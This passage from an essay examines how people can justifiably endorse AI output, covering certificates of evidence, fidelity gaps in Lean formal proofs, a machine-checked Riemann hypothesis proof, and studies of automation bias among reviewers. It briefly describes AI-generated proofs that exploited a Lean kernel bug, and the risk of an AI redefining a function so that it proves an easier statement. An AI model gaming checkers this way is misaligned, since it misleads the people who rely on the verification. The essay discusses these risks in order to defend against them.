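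Jülich adapts this rule from L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism in mathematics. Brouwer held that a mathematician must construct something before saying that it exists, and must derive a contradiction from the assumption that it exists before denying it. Similarly, a chatbot may not answer no just because it finds no evidence of corruption, since a denial needs its own certificate. If the certificates do not support exactly one answer, the chatbot must reply "Undetermined" and give the reason. This reply concerns only what the chatbot is entitled to say, and the secretary may still be corrupt or innocent.

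Jülich points out that a system able to certify a yes or a no in every case would amount to a complete method for deciding the question, and for many public questions nobody has such a method. Designers who would prefer a system that always gives a verdict can then avoid "Undetermined" only by letting the system give unsupported verdicts, treating missing evidence as a denial, or quietly dropping the hard cases.

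Suppose a lender asks the flood system whether the annual risk is below 1 in 100, and the answer depends on whether the drain under the road is clear. If the survey does not mention the drain, the system should reply "Undetermined" and give the reason. The engineer then knows to inspect the drain. A lender who has to decide today might prefer a best estimate. Jülich allows estimates of uncertainty as part of a certificate, but he objects to a hedged answer that people will treat as a verdict.

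Someone still has to read even a good certificate. An endorser can get grounds for endorsing an output by checking it herself, relying on the system's record on similar cases, or having a trusted tool check it. She can combine these methods, but each entitles her to say something different.

### Checking the output directly

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. If an AI system gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, however long the system took to find them. To check a flood estimate, the engineer has to work it out himself. He has to choose a gauge record, fit a curve to the yearly peaks, extend it to rarer floods and compare the resulting water levels with the floors of the houses. If he also gets about 1 in 200, he can say that he calculated the risk from these records by this method, and he can defend each step without mentioning the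 AI.

He still has not checked the readings or the survey. Going through the draft line by line is faster than redoing it, but it lets him say only that he found no error in its steps. He may not notice that the draft left out a large flood from before the authority moved the gauge, because the steps it does include all look correct.

### Relying on the system's record

If redoing the work would take too much effort, an endorser can rely on tests of the system, as computational reliabilists recommend. She can say that the system is right in, say, 95 percent of cases like this one. But she has not checked this particular output, and she may be wrong about which cases it resembles.

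Jülich does not think such a record is enough for a high-stakes public verdict, because a success rate describes a class of cases and not the grounds for a particular answer. If a chatbot has been right about 95 percent of politicians, that figure is not much use to a politician it accuses. To dispute the accusation, she needs to know which payment she supposedly took. This is a strong objection to publishing the verdict. It is a weaker objection to believing it, because a bystander who knows that the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time has a fairly good reason to think it is right about her.

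The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI undermines the trust scientists place in one another. Researchers constantly use results they cannot check, as when a biologist relies on a colleague's statistics. On a common view in the philosophy of science, the biologist has to trust her colleague, which is more than finding him reliable, and she can properly trust only someone whom others can hold to account. Scientists can use instruments on the same terms if an accountable person understands them well enough to vouch for their readings. But if nobody can follow how an AI system gets from the data to the result, Koskinen argues, nobody is in a position to take responsibility for that step, and other scientists have no one to trust for it. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science that depends on such systems produces knowledge.

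One reply is that scientists can vouch for tests of a system without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they could vouch for the evidence that it did. Koskinen could respond that patients can report whether their headaches have gone, whereas scientists often use AI where they cannot independently check whether it is right, for example to reconstruct the climate of a period that left few traces. Her objection is strong in such cases because there is no good record of accuracy for anyone to vouch for.

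Another possible reply is that science needs only reliable methods, not trust in this demanding sense. That would save the biologist's justification, but she would still have nobody to question about an unexpected result. A more promising reply is to let the opaque system propose an answer and have something simpler check it. If a short program can check every step of an AI's proof, mathematicians have to trust whoever wrote the program and whoever made sure it was checking the right thing, rather than the AI.

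### Having a tool check it

Suppose a lawyer runs a program that looks up every case cited in an AI-written brief. If it finds them all, she can say the cases exist, but the search does not show whether they support her argument.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) analyses such checks in terms of a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what the tool runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the tool's result, for example "proof accepted". A good tool closes the gap between the artefact and the verdict, but it cannot close the gap between the claim and the artefact, because only the artefact goes into it.

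In the flood report, the claim is that water has a 1 in 200 chance of entering the houses in any year, and the artefact is a computer model of the river. If someone entered a drain's width as 900 millimetres when it is really 600, the software may solve the model perfectly and still give the wrong answer for the site. Eigner and colleagues describe what different kinds of tool establish.

| Kind of tool | What a passing check establishes | What it leaves open |
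|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's claim |
| Symbolic algebra | An identity or decision holds under the stated assumptions | Whether a result checked on examples holds in general |
| Numerical computation | The numbers are right within a stated tolerance | Cases near the tolerance, and mistakes in setting up the problem |
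| Statistical software | The estimates and tests are right for the data and model supplied | Whether the author described that data and model |
| Physical simulation | The solution fits the simplified model | Whether the model and its inputs match the author's description |

Fidelity is whether the artefact means the same as the claim people will rely on. Failures of fidelity are easiest to see in mathematics, because mathematicians have tools that make the other gap very small.

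### How a correct check can miss the claim

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Lean's users also maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems.

The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a simple example of a misleading theorem. The intended theorem is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but the Lean version is that a prime number is odd if it equals 4. Lean's kernel accepts this theorem, which is true only because no prime equals 4 and so proves nothing about any actual prime.

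Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes the opposite mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. In a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers if n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. Anyone who tried would soon find the problem. A valid proof is therefore good evidence that a formal statement is not too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

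The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a chatbot that was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

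Bastounis and colleagues document a milder mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper with Lean code that it said formalised the paper's results. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses five, which makes it weaker, and reaches its bound by a different calculation. The Lean code still proves the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written lemma is wrong. But a mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound relies on an argument that Lean did not check.

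Eigner and colleagues would say that an artefact can be statement-faithful, meaning that it establishes the author's claim, without being argument-faithful, meaning that it follows the author's argument. The right statement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the paper also needs to know that the formal proof contains that lemma. Revising Lean code until the kernel accepts it doesn't require an AI to preserve the author's argument.

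### Why fidelity needs a person

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook author who takes an equation with several unknowns and a number n in it, such as x + y = n. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is school algebra if N exists. But x + y = n has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so here N does not exist, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

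With more complicated equations, no program can always tell whether N exists. Even a device that solved the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, would not be enough. For any one n, the device could determine whether a search for a solution would succeed. But if every n had a solution, someone using it to check each n in turn would never finish, and so would never learn that N did not exist. Lean would not catch the mistake either. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation makes r equal to 1 and the algebra goes through.

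The result rules out only a program that translates every possible text faithfully. A program might still do well on nearly everything mathematicians write, and people have no known way to settle all such equations either. Eigner and colleagues take the result to show that a human must stay involved. Their better argument is that some sentences are ambiguous until their author says what she meant. For example, a program can list the exact and rounded readings of "the largest value is 0.37", but the person responsible for the claim has to choose between them.

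Using other AI systems to check translations has failed at least once. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for changes of meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements in that book, but the user could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

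### Four decisions for the person

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure in which software does most of the work and a person makes decisions at four points. Before any tool runs, she states the claims, what would count as confirming them, and any interpretation she requires. For the flood report, she might specify that "flooding" includes rainwater from the hill. The software then freezes the list of claims so that the AI cannot replace a hard claim with an easier one.

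Several tools check each claim, each using its own translation of it. The AI also turns each translation back into an ordinary sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2 and b = 3 only". The person's second decision is whether the translations match what she meant. If they do not, she restates the claim and starts a new run.

A separate audit then compares the artefacts with the claims and lists the mismatches. One useful test is to change an assumption that should affect the result. If a check still passes after someone doubles the river's flow, it probably did not use the flow. At her third decision point, the person can order another attempt, accept a mismatch and label it, openly amend the claim, or stop and list what remains unproved. Finally, she accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms a record of which decisions she made and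 which the AI made.

Eigner and colleagues tested the tool stage on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Their software split the claim into an exact version and a rounded version, and Lean proved the exact one false and the rounded one true. An author who meant the rounded value can leave the sentence as it is, but one who meant the exact value should write 1/e.

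They ran this stage on only two short claims, did not run the audit, and did not measure how many mismatches the procedure would miss. In their version the same AI writes every translation, so it could repeat a misreading for all the tools. Their claim that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of fidelity is too strong, because two systems that misread sentences independently would seldom arrive at the same wrong reading. But models trained on much the same text are unlikely to misread independently. If every tool shares a misreading, the record will not reveal it, and only someone who knows what the author meant will notice.

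### Proofs too long to read

Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians had to decide whether to endorse one they could not read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof required a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on something like an experiment. He imagined Martians who accept theorems because a genius called Simon says he has verified them. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is better only because people have strong evidence that computers are reliable.

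Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, also combined a written argument with large computer calculations. After about four years of work, twelve referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer work. They had honestly endorsed a weaker claim than the one Hales had made. He then led a project that produced a formal proof in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof too.

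AI has made long proofs much more common. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers at once. In a post on Xena, Buzzard counts 722, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Eigner and colleagues count 719 and quote OpenAI's figure that about 42 percent of the top-line results have Lean formalisations. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

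A paper that comes with Lean code may still have an unchecked main result. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One such paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, rather than the conjecture itself. Someone who endorsed the paper because it "comes with Lean" would be vouching for the conjecture when the code gives them grounds to vouch only for the corollary.

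### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude, and made it public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had run past 250,000 pages, and said openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the lack of a written proof had one advantage, because the statement of the theorem was the only thing the Lean code could mistranslate.

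Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, answers them in turn.

**Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?** People had to settle this by reading. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every complex zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, excluding the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point s = 1, where the function has no proper value. Experts in Lean and number theory had gone over this definition carefully. The definition was also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's code.

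Other theorems are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof is good evidence that the statement doesn't claim too much, but the statement could still claim too little.

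**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that Lean could process all of it without errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files that compiled with no errors. Even a willing checker may be unable to compile proofs of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until he could compile it, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

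**Does the code prove that statement?** An AI could redefine the zeta function somewhere in the 17 million lines, then prove an easy result that only appears to be about the real one. Members of the community therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the library's Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

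Lean can accept an invalid proof if the proof exploits a fault in Lean itself. A few months earlier, someone had used AI to produce a false disproof of a famous conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An outdated version of a second checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers have fixed both bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless asked to, but he recommends using several checkers because they are unlikely to share a fault.

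Lean's own checker and a separate one, lean4lean, accepted every file of Alpöge's proof. A checker called nanoda, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, given the usual assumptions of set theory, its method cannot accept a false theorem.

Claude helped to find Alpöge's proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code. Claude also wrote one of the proof's checkers, con-leche, and con-leche's consistency proof, under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, and checkers that Claude did not write also accepted Alpöge's proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can download Sutherland's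 files and repeat his checks.

The referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture spent about four years reading it and ended up 99 percent certain that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to reach "full confidence" in a different proof, though hardly anybody had read it. They could do this because they only had to read a short statement and its definitions, and software could check the rest.

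### What the joint statement vouched for

In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certify that the Riemann hypothesis is stated and proved correctly. They give their reasons under each of Buzzard's questions, so a reader who has doubts can see what to challenge. This is close to what Jülich wants from a certificate.

It is unclear whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof, a single file containing the whole argument. The communities list the kernel among the programs that had checked it, but Maier reports that the kernel's run on the full export had not finished the next morning. The two accounts may describe different runs. This does not put the theorem in doubt, because the same kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files separately and other checkers had accepted the export. But people who rely on a sign-off need it to describe the checks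 accurately, even when a missing check would not change the answer.

The joint statement mentions only the Riemann hypothesis itself, but Alpöge's library proves four further theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Software accepted these proofs too, but somebody had to read their formal statements separately, because Mathlib's definition did not cover them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the three statements on Dirichlet L-functions, whose wording comes from the release itself. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that lie off the line. If Alpöge had written "at least" instead of "greater than", those two statements would have been false.

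Nobody vouched for an explanation of the proof. Maier wrote that, as of 22 November, no one could explain it from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who therefore lacked what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant for much of it. A number theorist could use the Riemann hypothesis the next day and cite the joint statement as her reason. But if she wanted to adapt a technique from the middle of the proof, there might be nobody who could tell her why that machine-checked step worked.

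The communities issued the statement under their collective name, and two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib endorsed it. A reader therefore has unusually good grounds for believing the theorem, but the statement names no individual who will answer questions about it.

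## How well people check what they sign

A proof in Lean is unusual because software can check every step. No program can do the same for a diagnosis, a legal filing or a flood report, so whoever signs one has to notice the mistakes. Researchers have measured how often people do, using either planted errors or mistakes that AI systems made on their own.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half error-free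 ones. Graders who did not know which physicians had received the errors scored their reasoning. Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 percent, and the others averaged 84.9 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1 percent and 90.5 percent of cases, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, so they do not directly measure how often the physicians resisted the planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians offered flawed advice got about 62 percent of the altered ones right. Some of them may never have seen the errors, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

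The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that flawed AI is worse than none. Part of the gap may come from the good advice that the comparison group received on the altered cases. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed the professionals' accuracy significantly below that baseline.

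An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each scan they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

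| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly with a right suggestion | Scans rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Pathologists did far better in a trial that used an AI system's natural mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), they read lung samples with and without the system's help. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. The trial counted 12 of those 120 readings as harmed because the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have misread some of those samples without any help.

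People may check more carefully when the task is their own job, which could explain such differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise cannot be the whole explanation.

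### Code, court files and web searches

Programmers had trouble judging even single lines of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result. Each programmer saw ten, about half of them wrong. They recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0 percent of the wrong ones as wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident when judging correct and wrong assertions, and more experienced programmers did no better.

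One of the programs takes two lists and returns the items they share, without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it fails whenever the first list contains a shared item twice, but 90 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion accepted it. The programmers weren't given any assertions written by people, so the experiment shows that such statements are hard to check, but not that AI authorship makes them harder to check.

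Law students did better with a tool designed to make checking easy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 students each review 12 real debt-collection cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes per case. The defendants had not responded, so the court would rule for the creditor if the paperwork met seven legal requirements. Some students worked alone, and others saw AI recommendations with supporting quotations from the files. The right answers for each case came from three research assistants who had reviewed it independently.

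Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students working alone, and 26 percent faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but relying on it also led them to make some errors that students working alone avoided. When creditors asked for too much money, students with the AI caught 17 of 18 cases and the others caught 11. For defects that should have ended the case, students with the AI caught 9 of 11 and the others caught 8.

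Checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, seems harder. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and in 10 of 12 attempts the participant left a wrong answer uncorrected. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how people would have done without the agent.

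The evidence on research is less direct. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which discusses human review in general, reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters insert, agree with one another only weakly and improve little with training. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI tool that helps researchers review literature, and 35 percent then said they highly trusted its summaries and reports without any human checking. This measures an attitude, and some of them might still check a summary before publishing it.

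All these experiments concern errors a reviewer could in principle see. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a legal draft can also leave out a controlling precedent or an important fact. Nothing in the draft indicates the omission, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Williams adds that nobody has measured how likely lawyers are to catch errors in AI drafts, although New York's courts treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

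### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The mammogram experiment is the clearest evidence for it, because the radiologists had the scans in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestions. The tendency is older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and ten percent led to unnecessary drugs.

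People may follow bad advice from other people as readily as bad advice from an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it carried. If that is typical, an engineer who signs a junior colleague's draft faces much the same risk as one who signs an AI's.

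One null result comes from ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. That seems too strong, because doctors who copied correct assessments might write much the same notes as doctors who reached them independently.

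In *HAIF*, a proposal for managing teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) argues that people scrutinize AI output less because it looks polished, but offers no data. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible and found no study that had tested it directly. Kaufman and colleagues come closest. They showed some programmers an explanation that left out part of what an assertion required. These programmers were more confident than those who saw no explanation, and less accurate than those who saw an exact one. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A direct test would put the same error into a fluent draft and a clumsy one and compare how many people caught it.

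Reviewers may also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss it more often when it is rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a related experiment, though its reviewers were AI systems. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told that only 3 percent did, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. They always corrected an error when they looked up a line that exposed it, so they failed for lack of effort rather than ability. The experiment counted each escaped error as 600 minutes of later work. On that assumption, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135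 minutes of later work.

Experiments with planted errors can hide this problem because they make errors so common. Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations in the flawed group, and nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Reviewers might do worse when only one draft in fifty is wrong. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against this, since its system was wrong only 2.3 percent of the time and did little measured harm.

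A simpler problem is having too little time to check. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes for each debt case. The files average 55 pages, which leaves little more than four seconds a page. The programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97, which suggests that a deadline would mostly cut into the checking that catches errors. In the one experiment on time pressure, however, pathologists under pressure made more severe automation-bias errors but did not make them more often, as Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

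Reviewers run short of time partly because output can grow much faster than their capacity to review it. Bara notes that an AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds, but a person may need hours to validate it. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, the 27 workers interviewed in Kenya and Nigeria said that drafting was rarely the hard part; most of the effort went into making drafts fit to send to clients. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of developers said that half-baked AI solutions left them with more debugging. These sources show that the workload grows, but they do not measure how many more errors get through as a result.

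Reviewers can use AI for some of the checking, but this gives them less independent evidence than they might expect. If an AI writes both a program and its tests, the programmer has to check both the program and whether the tests capture what she wanted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes, because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

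### When a human check helps and when it hurts

A human check tends to help when the person is better at the task than the AI. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, working together improved the results when people were more accurate than the AI, but the AI did better alone when it was more accurate.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92 percent, according to epocrates, but physicians using it reached 76 percent. Some physicians may have overruled good answers, and others may have asked the model poor questions. Many people overrule machines. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrusted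 algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. This distrust was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

The programmers' results show how checking can make things worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assertions are wrong and the programmers judge them as accurately as they did in the experiment. They would catch about 25 of the 50 but also reject about 248 of the 950 correct ones. Rewriting everything they rejected would reduce the number of errors only if fewer than 9 percent of the rewritten assertions were wrong. Programmers who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer correct assertions, and perhaps fewer wrong ones too. Giving rejected assertions a second look before replacing them would be safer but would take more time.

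Human review is most clearly useful when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, as the flood engineer does after seeing the blocked drain. Similarly, the workers in Kenya and Nigeria corrected drafts that got local policies, market norms or ways of speaking wrong, and their tools could not have fixed those errors unprompted. Review can also help when people and machines make different mistakes. In the Los Angeles experiment, students with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were small and could be due to chance.

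The people who gain most from AI may be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders but did not help specialists. Yet the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were the most easily misled. If a hospital gives junior doctors an AI system and relies on them to catch its errors, their average accuracy could rise while they accept most of its mistakes.

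### What helps reviewers catch more

The best-known remedy is to have people reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making 199 participants think before accepting an AI's answer. Unlike explanations, these measures reduced over-reliance, though they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, and the benefits went mainly to people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. A company that chose review software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the versions that work best.

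An engineer who estimates the flood risk before opening the draft does much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Jarmak suggests reserving such measures for consequential decisions and for situations where people tend to accept outputs automatically. That seems sensible, but nobody has shown that it works for AI agents that produce large amounts of code.

Explanations help less than many designers hope. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. This may be why the law students benefited from quotations they could look up in the file, while the programmers got no overall benefit from an explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another study, in which clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were 61.7 percent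 accurate. With explanations, they were 63.9 percent accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Two attempts to improve the display also had disappointing results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which software highlighted the parts of a program where the model's uncertainty was highest, and programmers behaved no differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

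Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped, or what happens when the other models share the mistake and the light is green, which could make physicians even less likely to catch it.

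Managers can also plant known errors among the real drafts. Airports similarly project images of weapons into scans of real luggage. Planting errors lets managers measure directly how many of them a reviewer catches, and it might keep reviewers alert because they encounter errors more often. But checking planted errors takes up some of the reviewer's time, and someone has to remove every one before anyone relies on the draft. We still lack good evidence that planted errors make people better at reviewing AI outputs.

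Only indirect evidence supports reviewing fewer items in more depth. Law students working without AI, with ten minutes per case, caught 8 of 11 defects that should have ended a case. Court staff, with about four minutes per case, approved all six cases with such defects in a sample of 92. But the students also had a checklist and reviewed different cases, and they wrongly rejected 18 percent of the valid cases on the same question. A firm that reviews fewer items must also decide which to leave out. If it uses software to decide, someone should still read a sample of the omitted items to find out what the software misses.

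### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an endorsement given without a check that could have led to refusal. Outsiders can rarely watch the check, but a lender or insurer can ask for records of it.

The refusal rate is the easiest record to ask for and the easiest to misread. The Los Angeles court rejected none of the 92 requests in the sample, but the later audit found that it should have rejected six. If the staff had had an even chance of catching each defect, they would have missed all six only one time in 64. We can learn from the absence of refusals here only because the auditors had established how many requests the court should have refused. If an engineer refuses nothing, the lender could pay a second engineer to check a random sample of the reports he signed. A high refusal rate does not prove careful checking either, since the programmers who rejected a quarter of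 the correct assertions still missed half of the wrong ones.

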